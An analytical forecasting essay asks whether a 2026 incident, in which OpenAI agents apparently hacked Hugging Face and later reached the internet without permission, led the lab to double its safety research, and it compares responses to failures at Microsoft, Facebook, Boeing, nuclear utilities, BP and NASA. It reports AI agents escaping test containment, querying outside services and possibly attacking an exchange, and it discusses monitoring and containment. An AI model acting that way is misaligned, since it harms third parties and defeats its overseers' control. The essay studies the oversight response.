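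OpenAI published only one figure, an estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That work is only part of the company's total computing, and the safety share excludes the cost of running monitors.

Counting monitoring as safety research can make a lab appear to have expanded that research when it hasn't. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute, with 6 in safety research and 30 in work that needs monitoring. If monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the work it covers, it adds 6 units. A journalist who counted those units as safety would see its share nearly double, from 6% to about 11% (12/106), even though the lab had run no new alignment experiments.

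OpenAI did describe new alignment work, in three areas:

- teaching models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, and grading them on how they completed a task as well as whether they did
- teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents
- keeping models within their original task and permissions during long assignments

Some of this is clearly safety research, such as studying how an agent comes to trust a stranger's instructions. Other parts are harder to classify. An agent that recognises a broken task and asks about it is safer but also more useful to paying customers, and the resolution criteria exclude work that also improves capabilities. OpenAI also wrote that it was applying its existing "core alignment techniques" at more stages of training, which may do a great deal of good without being research.

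OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a four-part plan: securing the research infrastructure, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Three of the four parts fall outside safety research. This is weak evidence about budgets, because one part could cost more than the other three together. Still, OpenAI described its security work as requiring substantial engineering effort and gave no comparable account of the effort involved in the alignment work.

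According to the August 18 post, many workloads involving Astra had to wait until staff moved them into more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first. Safety researchers may therefore have had an unusually large share of the compute in use for some weeks, but that advantage ends once the other workloads have moved too.

A pause also raises the safety share temporarily, because it reduces the compute used for other research until training resumes. Suppose a lab has 6 units of compute in safety research and 94 in other research. If it stops half of the other research for two weeks, that research averages 86.8 units over a 13-week quarter, and the safety share rises to 6.5%. Stopping all of it for two weeks gives 7.0%. The lab would have to stop all other research for about seven weeks to double the share to 12% without adding safety compute. So OpenAI's two-week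 halt cannot have produced a doubling by itself, though the longer hold on its largest run and the second pause in September might have raised the quarterly figure noticeably.

OpenAI's later posts have the same emphasis. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, covers isolation and using the company's strongest models to attack its own defences. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts between October 7 and November 9, including one about a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. None of the titles mentions adding people or compute for alignment research, and the company files the most relevant post, on detecting misalignment, under security. The page is incomplete because OpenAI publishes some alignment work on a separate site.

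Alignment research probably received some additional resources, because OpenAI's leaders had a public failure, a diagnosis that pointed to training, and a large run that could not start without better evidence of alignment. The published record is consistent with an increase of either 20% or 150%, and only the second would meet the threshold.

### The second failure

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was testing on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. Kahn notes that this was the first such failure OpenAI had reported since it tightened security in August. The August measures were therefore not enough to prevent another such failure, whether or not they included enough research.

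The second pause was broader than the first in at least one respect. In July and August OpenAI halted one kind of training for two weeks, and the most sensitive work resumed case by case. In September Micah Carroll, an OpenAI preparedness lead, wrote that all use of the company's most capable models would stay paused until staff had hardened the systems further. Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack the system again to look for others. These conditions did not require it to find out why the agent had looked for a way out.

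OpenAI first responded to each failure by repairing the containment. That is sensible, because a lab can fix a known gap in days, while nobody knows how long it takes to understand a model's motives. But repeated failed repairs could raise research budgets more than one dramatic break-in, because after a second or third incident leaders find it harder to believe that the next fix will be enough. OpenAI proposed safety documentation for training runs only three days after reporting the September failure, although it may well have been drafting the proposal for some time.

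The full extent of the September problem was also unclear at first. Transluce, an independent AI research organization, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not responded to the claim when Kahn's article appeared.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assesses whether models could cause catastrophes, so the report may count against the view that OpenAI was moving people towards safety. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the move as part of a restructuring. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

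Some of the reorganisation is less controversial. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 11 that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, so the merger cannot have been a response to it. Carroll's job title in September included the word "preparedness", which is slight evidence for the company's side of the dispute, although a title can stay in use after a team is dissolved.

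For the forecast, what the team's current or former members work on matters more than whether the team exists. If 20 people who tested models for dangerous capabilities kept doing so in other groups, the amount of safety work did not change, but if they now spend half their time making products, it fell. Merging safety with research could bring alignment researchers closer to the training runs they want to influence or leave nobody in charge of protecting their time, and outsiders cannot tell which happened here.

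If nobody can establish what share of its compute OpenAI devoted to safety research from April to June 2026, the resolution criteria instead use the share of its research staff who worked on safety that quarter. But OpenAI redrew the boundary between safety and research a few days after the quarter ended. A judge who used the new organization chart could find a large rise or fall in safety staff even though nobody's work had changed.

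### What other labs did

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example in August. Constantin reported at the time that it saw no need to pause. Yet both Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Three labs thus had broadly similar failures in a single summer, but only one is known to have slowed its training in response, and none has announced a specific increase in safety research. Similar failures evidently do not produce similar responses, although OpenAI's incident was the most conspicuous and did the most reputational damage.

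Anthropic happens to have the best baseline for measuring a change. It estimated that safety received 6% of its research compute from July 13 to 20, a period that ended the day before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Comparable figures for 2027 would show whether Anthropic's priorities changed after a rival's warning shot. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for OpenAI, the lab responsible for the incident.

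Anthropic's clearest change of course came on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, which is good reason not to count the delay as a response to a warning shot at Anthropic. The Hugging Face incident could still have contributed, since Amodei had cited it in September as one reason for slower AI development. It could have changed his views in the summer and so influenced the November decision without directly triggering it.

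A delay for the sake of alignment sounds more promising for the fifth link than a delay for repairs, but it still matters whether the chips and researchers that would have worked on the new model go to alignment research. They could instead go to other models or to customers, and Amodei's announcement of a later start date does not determine which.

OpenAI's leaders meanwhile asked others to join them. In August, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate this kind of pacing "across labs and across countries" (Fortune (2026)). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary joint pause at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026). In a policy statement, OpenAI also quoted Pachocki's call for "extreme caution", promised to work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards, and supported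 international rules on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards.

None of these proposals is an agreement to slow down together. They matter to the forecast because a lab that expects its rivals to slow down loses less by moving compute into safety research. Making such a proposal is also a very easy way for a lab to respond to a warning shot. At least at first, a leader who sincerely wants a joint pause would say much the same things as one who wants to look responsible while carrying on.

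### What else could explain the changes

OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to the possibility that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's framework already required stronger safeguards for such a model. OpenAI would therefore have tightened its controls on Astra in August even if no agent had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra was not involved in the break-in.

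The order of events separates some of these effects. On July 28, Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI didn't reach its conclusion about Astra until August 6, so the attack must have caused the start of the two-week halt. The monitoring rules can also be separated fairly neatly by cause. OpenAI requires monitoring of training and tests that involve tools for every model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It added a wider rule covering all tool use only for Astra, and only after the cyber results. Astra was also the main reason for the pause on Astra workloads that fell short of the new security standard.

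The hold on the largest training run is harder to attribute to one reason, because both applied by the time OpenAI announced it. The break-in may also have led staff to read Astra's test results more cautiously than they would have in June. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests confirmed the capability by September 1, so that caution probably doesn't explain much of the August decision.

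Public pressure explains the labs' actions in the autumn better than those in the summer. The resignation and viral warnings that dominated the news in September came after OpenAI had announced its August measures, so they could not have caused those measures. They may well have influenced Altman's remarks about a joint pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. In July and August, the pressure came mostly from Hugging Face, other AI executives and state officials, and it resulted from the incident. It should therefore be counted as part of the incident's effect rather than as a rival cause, since outside pressure is one way a warning shot is supposed to work.

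OpenAI was also short of compute. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. A company in that position might lose less from a training pause than it seems, because it can use the chips to serve customers. The shortage could explain a greater willingness to slow down, but it would tend to make a lasting increase in safety compute less likely, since more uses would compete for the same chips.

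Planned share sales are the weakest of these explanations. Anthropic was preparing to go public in the autumn, and a company about to sell shares has reasons both to look careful to regulators and to keep growing for investors. The motive could therefore explain almost any decision, including a pause or a refusal to pause. No public evidence links a particular safety decision at Anthropic or OpenAI to a share sale.

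The incident probably caused the July halt, the wider monitoring and at least some of the new alignment work. Astra probably caused the most expensive security restrictions. Nobody knows how much safety research grew, so its growth can't be divided between the two.

### Scoring the links

The scores below are for OpenAI, as of early December 2026.

| Link | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Word reaches the leaders | Failed until July 19, then held | Staff missed or dismissed three earlier signs; the September failure became public within five days |
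| 2. People who can apply pressure find out | Held | Hugging Face went public first, and researchers and officials kept digging |
| 3. People blame the AI's behaviour | Held by late August | OpenAI traced the behaviour to its own training |
| 4. Leaders find their safety research inadequate | Probably held | OpenAI shelved a model over alignment results, but released another soon afterwards |
| 5. Resources move into research | Unknown in size | Staff moved, but OpenAI published no numbers; most of the visible spending went to security and monitoring |
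| 6. The change lasts | Too early | The four quarters that must follow a doubling have not passed |

The first four scores give some support to the view that warning shots work, but this case was unusually favourable on those links. The victim was a well-known company in the same industry, the evidence was extensive, and the lab accepted the term "warning shot" within about five weeks of disclosing its role. Even with these advantages, the chain becomes hard to trace at the step where money and compute have to move.

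Waiting will not settle the fifth link unless OpenAI releases its figures or lets someone else examine them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announces that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside the company to evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published two days later, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. The assessments, as announced, don't cover how OpenAI divides its research compute, and an assessor would need the company's agreement to examine that.

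### Why the answer must wait until late 2027

The model resolution criteria were written for incidents in 2027, but they can also apply to this one. The baseline is OpenAI's safety share in April to June 2026, the last full quarter before the incident. The share must reach twice the baseline in one of the next four quarters, the last of which ends on June 30, 2027, and then stay there for four more.

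The earliest possible yes would require the share of resources going to safety research to double between July and September 2026 and be sustained in every quarter until September 30, 2027. A judge could confirm this around the end of 2027, allowing three months for late figures. If the share first doubled between April and June 2027, the test would run until June 30, 2028.

A no could come sooner, because if the share has not doubled in any quarter by the end of June 2027, later increases will not change the result. A judge who gets the figures promptly could say so that autumn. A share that doubled early and then slipped back would also fail unless it doubled again before the deadline and stayed at that level. Until then, a forecaster should record the case as unresolved. OpenAI has published nothing, but missing data does not show a refusal to act. Counting the August announcements as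 a yes would repeat the mistake of 2023.

The September failure does not add a second case to a table of past warning shots, because both incidents would be judged on the same company's budget over the same quarters. The last full quarter before September 20 is also April to June 2026, and the same four quarters end within the following year. Any doubling that counted for one incident would therefore count for the other.

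## How companies in other industries responded to their own safety failures

OpenAI's case is still open, so completed cases have to come from other industries. The 12 useful ones are one each from Microsoft, Facebook, Uber, Cruise, the chemical industry and US nuclear operators, and two each from Boeing, BP and, for a public-sector comparison, NASA.

A case counts as a doubling if safety's share of the organization's total staff or budget at least doubled within a year of the failure. This is looser than the threshold for AI labs, because safety here includes inspections, content moderation, compliance and, at software companies, security work. A case is "unknown" if the figures cited here are not enough to classify it, although the organization may well have records that are.

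### Microsoft stops writing code

In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda, programs that copy themselves between computers, spread through hundreds of thousands of machines running Microsoft software. On January 15, 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, emailed every employee to say that security was now a top priority. The company called the effort Trustworthy Computing.

The next month, Microsoft's Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server product, according to Directions on Microsoft (2002), a research firm. eWeek counted more than 70 development teams that left their projects for security training. About 8,500 engineers reviewed existing code for weaknesses. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* quotes Gates as saying the company had expected the work to take 30 days, but that it took nearly twice as long and cost over $100 million.

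Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, adds that most of the $100 million was the cost of halting development. The figure therefore mainly reflects features Microsoft didn't write, and is little guide to what the company spent on security afterward. Two months of work by 8,500 engineers equals a year's work by about 1,400. Under the resolution criteria for labs, the halt alone would have produced one quarter of exceptionally high security effort, and the question would then have resolved no.

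Some of the change lasted. By September 2002 most of the publicity had faded, but Microsoft was extending its security training for developers (Fisher, 2002, *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*). It also began to review the security of every product before release (eWeek, *Microsoft Security Efforts Just the Beginning*). One long-time critic still thought the company had to do more (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003, *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*), but ten years after the email, experts inside and outside Microsoft agreed that Windows had become much harder to attack (Silicon UK, *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*). In 2014 Microsoft broke up the Trustworthy Computing group and moved its work into other divisions. In 2024 a US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate after Chinese hackers got into officials' email accounts.

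The worms were probably only part of the reason for the halt. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) includes an insider's account of how it came about. Engineers had already held a smaller "stand down" to fix another product, .NET. Craig Mundie, a senior executive, was working on a company-wide plan. In December 2001, Gates received a new book by Microsoft's own security specialists and read it within days. When he decided to act, the company had already tried the method and had people who could teach it. This fits MIRI's view that a warning shot works better if a response is ready.

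Microsoft is the closest match to a frontier lab in how fast it could move people, since both employ software engineers, whom a determined leader can reassign within weeks. OpenAI's two-week training halt was a similar decision. But Microsoft had little to fear from rivals in desktop software, while a lab that stops for two months may lose its lead. Microsoft's engineers also knew roughly what to look for. A reviewer can find a coding error, fix it and check the fix, but nobody has a comparable procedure for finding out why a model tries to leave its test environment.

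### Facebook hires 10,000 people, then 20,000 more

In the autumn of 2017, US senators questioned Facebook about Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The company promised to double its safety and security staff to 20,000, including contractors, by the end of 2018 (The Independent's *Facebook says it will double its cyber safety and security staff*). It later reported, in a document the Senate Intelligence Committee published, that it had more than doubled the number, to over 20,000. Wagner (2021) reported that by September 2021 the staff had reached 40,000 and safety and security spending since the election had exceeded $13 billion (*Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*).

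The clearest doubling among the 12 cases was in Facebook's safety and security staff, but only in headcount, which rose from 10,000 to 20,000 during 2018. Business Insider reported that Facebook's full-time workforce grew 42% that year, to 35,500, which implies about 25,000 at the start. The number of safety and security workers per 100 full-time employees therefore rose from about 40 to 56, an increase of two-fifths. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, loosely mentioned a figure of 30,000 safety and security workers on a call with investors, which would make the ratio 85 per 100, slightly more than double. These ratios are not true shares of the workforce, because many of the safety workers were contractors, whom the 35,500 excludes.

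Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook's safety measures had raised costs and in some cases reduced revenue. Legislators and the press had pushed for the spending, but Zuckerberg could also approve it without fear of dismissal because he controlled a majority of the shareholder votes, and few heads of frontier labs have that much job security.

The later retreat is easier to see in particular teams than in the total headcount. Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation, after the 2020 US election. Its parent company, Meta, cut about 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, some of them in safety teams, yet in late 2023 it still cited a total of about 40,000 people in safety and security. In January 2025 it announced the end of its US fact-checking programme and looser rules on what users may post. Forecasters would have missed the retreat if they had followed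 only the total, and overestimated it if they had followed only the news about disbanded teams. The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team presents the same difficulty.

Like the AI labs, Facebook grew fast and had to answer to politicians for harms it struggled to measure. It differs mainly in the kind of work it paid for. Arise TV's *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016* notes that the company's 40,000 safety and security workers include outside contractors who moderate content. A company can hire thousands of moderators in a year because each can learn the rules in weeks, but a lab could not recruit 10,000 alignment researchers at any price.

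### Boeing fails again after reform

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators worldwide grounded the model, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

In September 2019 Boeing set up a Product and Services Safety organization and announced that its engineers would report to the chief engineer rather than to the heads of their business units. The board had also created a permanent safety committee. These changes gave people with concerns a more direct way to reach senior leadership, as the first link in the chain requires. The number of people and amount of money reallocated as part of these changes are unknown.

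In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX. This is the best-known dollar figure from the crashes, but none of it was for safety work. About $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and the remaining $244 million or so was a fine. A company can therefore lose a lot of money after an accident without spending more on safety.

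On January 5, 2024, two days before the settlement's three-year term ended, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. US investigators found that Boeing's factory workers had removed the plug to allow a repair, and that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. In February, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the two crashes reported a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff.

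Boeing's 2019 reforms mostly changed how engineers raise design problems, a weakness the crashes had exposed, but the 2024 failure happened on the factory floor. Regulators then turned to manufacturing. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production, and a 2025 agreement with the Justice Department committed the company to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Without a figure for earlier spending, we cannot tell whether Boeing's spending in these areas doubled.

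Boeing also shows how a good safety record can mislead observers. In 2011, *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US Oil Spill Commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, presented civil aviation as a model for the oil industry. It reported that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines flew at least ten times as many flights. It also praised letting a manufacturer's own engineers approve technical data on the regulator's behalf. After the MAX crashes, congressional investigators criticised the regulator for delegating too much to Boeing.

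Like a frontier lab, Boeing was racing a close rival (Airbus had launched a more efficient competitor to the 737) and did much of its own product testing. But Boeing cannot sell an aircraft without a certificate, which regulators can revoke. No AI lab in the United States faces outside pressure that strong. This pressure did not prevent a second failure at Boeing within five years, so strong pressure on a lab may not lead to lasting change either.

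### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, and the plant contained most of the radiation, so it was a near miss as well as a warning shot. Later that year, Selby, the chairman of a utility company, said in a speech titled *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events* that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life".

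In April, eight senior utility executives formed a committee to direct the industry's response. The committee had the industry's research institute set up a Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which published a 380-page analysis of the accident by the end of July. The center's staff identified about two dozen contributing factors and found that a small change in almost any one of them would have prevented the damage. But they did not recommend fixing every factor, because some remedies would interfere with others.

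The industry's most important creation was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded that December to inspect its members' plants. Selby expected it to need about 200 staff. According to the Oil Spill Commission, by 2010 it had about 400, including some 60 on loan from utilities, and a budget of $99 million. It works like this:

1. Every two years a team of about 20 people, many of them employees of other utilities, examines a site. The whole process takes five or six weeks.
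2. INPO gives the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which means that it must shut down.
3. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot.
4. The industry's mutual insurer sees the grades and charges well-run plants less. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its cover.

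Nuclear executives take INPO seriously. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one told Claims Journal (2010). According to Rees in *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO, they do so because an accident at any plant could ruin every other company that owned one, hence the book's title.

INPO's authority took years to develop. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which senior executives reviewed it and gave it more power. The Oil Spill Commission dates the turning point to 1988. Since 1984, INPO had been reporting problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including operators asleep on the job. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down, INPO's reviewers condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their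 jobs. A forecaster assessing the industry 12 months after Three Mile Island would have seen a new organization with few staff and little power, and could not have known it would still be inspecting plants 47 years later.

The NRC itself grew, but it did not come close to doubling in size. In September 1979 it had about 3,034 posts and a budget of $363 million for the coming year, before any extra money (NRC, 1979). For the year after that, it requested 3,507 posts and $495 million, increases of 16% and 36%, and named the accident as the main reason. Size is the better measure here because the whole agency works on nuclear safety, so the share of its resources spent on safety could not have doubled.

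The nuclear industry, which is famous for transforming its safety culture, evidently spent heavily on equipment first. Much more money went into equipment than into inspections. *Three Mile Island-2* (1982) estimated the necessary modifications at about $50 million per plant, while INPO's entire 2010 budget was less than $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. These figures aren't directly comparable, because inspections are an annual cost and modifications are mostly a one-time cost.

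INPO has probably lasted partly because safety turned out to be profitable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes an INPO executive who says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. But new companies have not learned this from experience. Every US utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, while only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

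Like nuclear utilities, frontier labs are few and technically sophisticated, and they share a reputation. They differ most in how they compete. A nuclear utility in 1979 usually had a regional monopoly and lost nothing if its neighbour became safer or ran better, so in the race model's terms its enmity was close to zero. It could send its best engineers to inspect another company's plant for a month. OpenAI would be reluctant to let Anthropic's engineers do the same, and labs have no mutual insurer that could punish them for refusing.

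### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company spent the following year fighting a hostile takeover, then sold several large businesses. In August 1985 a leak at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. The share of its staff or budget that went to safety before and after Bhopal is unknown.

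The chemical industry's collective response came slowly. Canadian chemical companies launched a code of conduct called Responsible Care in 1985, and the US trade association adopted it in October 1989, nearly five years after the leak. By then public opinion of the industry had become much worse. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and officials distrust. The US code contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One board member of the trade association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

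King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than non-members, using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry branch would normally emit that year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate. They counted a company as improving if its plants' emissions fell relative to those of similar plants.

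In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second test, which controlled for fixed differences between companies, found no significant effect. But that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox conclude that the programme attracted a disproportionate number of poor performers and did too little to discipline them.

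The result covers emissions rather than accidents, and the code may have done more for emergency planning, which the study did not measure. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by almost half over the decade, and non-members cut theirs faster after 1990 while members did not, possibly because the code drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in the later study *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, followed 2,735 plants until 2001, corrected for which companies chose to join, and also found no benefit on average.

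Responsible Care had no outside checks on compliance before 2002. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, which describes King's research, lists impartial evaluation and the threat of an outside penalty among the things that make such programmes work. INPO had both. The White House accord for AI companies has auditors but no penalties, which places it between Responsible Care and INPO. A lab's signature on an industry code is very weak evidence that it will move resources into safety research, especially because the labs with the worst records have the most to gain from signing.

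### BP measures the wrong kind of safety

BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious accidents within two weeks in 2000, and the chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The Oil Spill Commission quotes US investigators who found that BP had never systematically applied the lessons of Grangemouth. The investigators also found that BP had aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005.

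BP had improved by its own measure, since injuries and spills fell by about 75% over the decade from 1999. But injury rates mostly capture slips and falls. They are a poor measure of process safety, which means preventing explosions and leaks through good design and maintenance. A lab could make a similar mistake if it counted how often its monitors stop a misbehaving agent and took a decline as proof that its models were better aligned.

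An independent panel made ten recommendations in 2007, and BP hired an outside expert to track its progress. By the end of 2009 its US refineries had met nearly all of that year's milestones, although the expert thought much work remained. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. Offshore drilling was outside the expert's job, which was to monitor refineries and their management.

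After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP replaced its chief executive and created a safety division with the power to intervene anywhere in the company. It also promised $500 million over ten years for independent research, mainly into the effects of oil spills on the Gulf of Mexico. It is unknown how large the new division was compared with BP's earlier safety staff.

BP is much larger and more spread out than an AI lab, and its contractors ran the rig. Lessons should be easier to share in a lab, which trains its models within one organization. Even so, OpenAI's leaders didn't learn about the improvised message board for weeks.

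### Self-driving cars and NASA

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with one employee at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests, and Uber closed its self-driving operation in the state. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, it put two employees in each car. US investigators found that at the time of the crash the self-driving unit had no safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The usual test of whether the safety share doubled doesn't work here because that share started at zero. Uber sold the unit in 2020.

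In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a San Francisco pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California regulators suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had withheld video of the dragging. The chief executive resigned, Cruise appointed a chief safety officer, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff. If the layoffs spared all safety staff, their share of the workforce would have risen by about a third (1/0.76 = 1.32) even with no new hires. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later.

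Both companies were developing AI in a race against rivals, much as frontier labs are. But each was a loss-making unit of a larger company, which eventually closed it. An incident could threaten the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic too, but they depend on AI for their revenue and couldn't solve the problem by selling their AI division.

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. It created a new safety office at headquarters, as a presidential commission had recommended, and did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. When Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing another seven, the investigators concluded that many of the old problems had returned, including schedule pressure and safety staff who failed to speak up. NASA then founded an Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists run their own tests and analyses. NASA has no shareholders and had no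 competing shuttle programme, so commercial pressure cannot explain the relapse. Congress also sets NASA's budget, so the agency's leaders could not have doubled safety spending by themselves.

### The coded cases

| Case | Resources moved | Safety share at least doubled within a year? | Did the change last? | Who forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, worms of 2001 | 8,500 engineers for about two months; over $100 million, mostly in lost development | Yes during the halt; unknown afterwards | Reviews and training did; the halt ended | Its chairman, with customers complaining |
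| Facebook, election interference | From 10,000 to over 20,000 safety and security workers | Headcount yes; share unclear | Partly | Senators and the press |
| Uber, Tempe death | Second employee in each car; new safety staff, number unknown | Unknown | No; Uber sold the unit | Arizona's governor, federal investigators |
| Cruise, 2023 collision | New chief safety officer; other amounts unknown | Unknown | No; its owner ended the business | California regulators, General Motors |
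| Boeing, 737 MAX crashes | New safety organization and board committee, size unknown | Unknown | The structure did, but it did not prevent the 2024 failure | Aviation regulators, Congress, prosecutors |
| Boeing, door plug | $455 million promised for compliance, safety and quality | Unknown | Too early | Aviation regulators, prosecutors |
| BP, Texas City | Refinery safety programme under an outside monitor, size unknown | Unknown | In refineries, at least until 2009 | Federal investigators |
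| BP, Deepwater Horizon | New safety division, size unknown; $500 million for outside research | Unknown | Unknown | US government, public anger |
| Union Carbide and the chemical industry, Bhopal | Code of more than 100 practices; amounts unknown | Unknown | The code did; members did not improve faster | Public distrust |
| US nuclear operators, Three Mile Island | INPO, planned at 200 staff; about $50 million in modifications per plant | Unknown | Yes | Other utilities, the NRC, insurers |
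| NASA, Challenger | New safety office, size unknown | Unknown | No, according to the Columbia investigators | Presidential commission |
| NASA, Columbia | New engineering and safety centre, size unknown | Unknown | The centre outlived the shuttle | Accident investigators, Congress |

The answer to the most important question is unknown in 10 of the 12 cases and a qualified yes in the other two. Simply counting cases therefore can't produce a base rate, and any probability estimated from the table depends on an assumption about the unknowns. The table is more informative about who applied the pressure, which was outsiders in almost every case. Microsoft, where the leadership moved first, was also the company that already had a plan under way.

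### Operations before research

Most of these organizations put their resources into inspections, training, equipment or compliance. Even Microsoft's engineers spent their two months applying known methods to existing code. The equivalent for a lab would be adding more monitors to its agents and tightening security on its test environments, which is mostly what OpenAI visibly did in 2026.

The exceptions are small or short-lived. The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center studied the causes of the Three Mile Island accident, and NASA's new centre investigates technical problems. BP's $500 million funded research, but mostly into the effects of spilled oil rather than how to prevent blowouts. The Oil Spill Commission quotes a professor of petroleum engineering who told Congress in 2010 that the oil industry had eliminated most of its research capabilities.

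The NRC's research programme provides the best figures. A National Academies committee found that its budget in fiscal 1986 was twice what it had been a decade earlier but less than half its 1981 peak, so the peak must have been more than four times the mid-1970s level. The rise probably began before Three Mile Island, and high inflation exaggerates it. The fall is clearer, because inflation made the real cuts deeper than the dollar figures suggest. Congress made these cuts while INPO's inspections continued. Research may be easier to cut than inspections, since a cancelled study isn't obviously missed until someone needs its results.

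Labs may do more research after a failure than these organizations did. Boeing knew how to fit bolts and BP knew how to maintain a pipe, but a lab that doesn't know how to make a model behave reliably can't fix the problem by applying its rules more strictly. It also already employs people who could look for an answer. But a lab can still delay the need for that answer by improving containment, as OpenAI did after both of its failures. The industrial cases should probably leave a forecaster less confident in the fifth link, in which resources go to research, than their reputation for reform suggests.

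### The accidents that never became case studies

These 12 cases became well known because the failure was shocking, the response was impressive or the company failed again. The Oil Spill Commission recommends learning from Exxon and the US Navy. Exxon introduced a strict safety system after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. The Navy created a certification programme within 54 days of losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963 and has not lost a certified submarine since. Both are good models for a company that wants to improve, but the commission picked them for their success, so they are poor evidence of how often companies improve after a failure.

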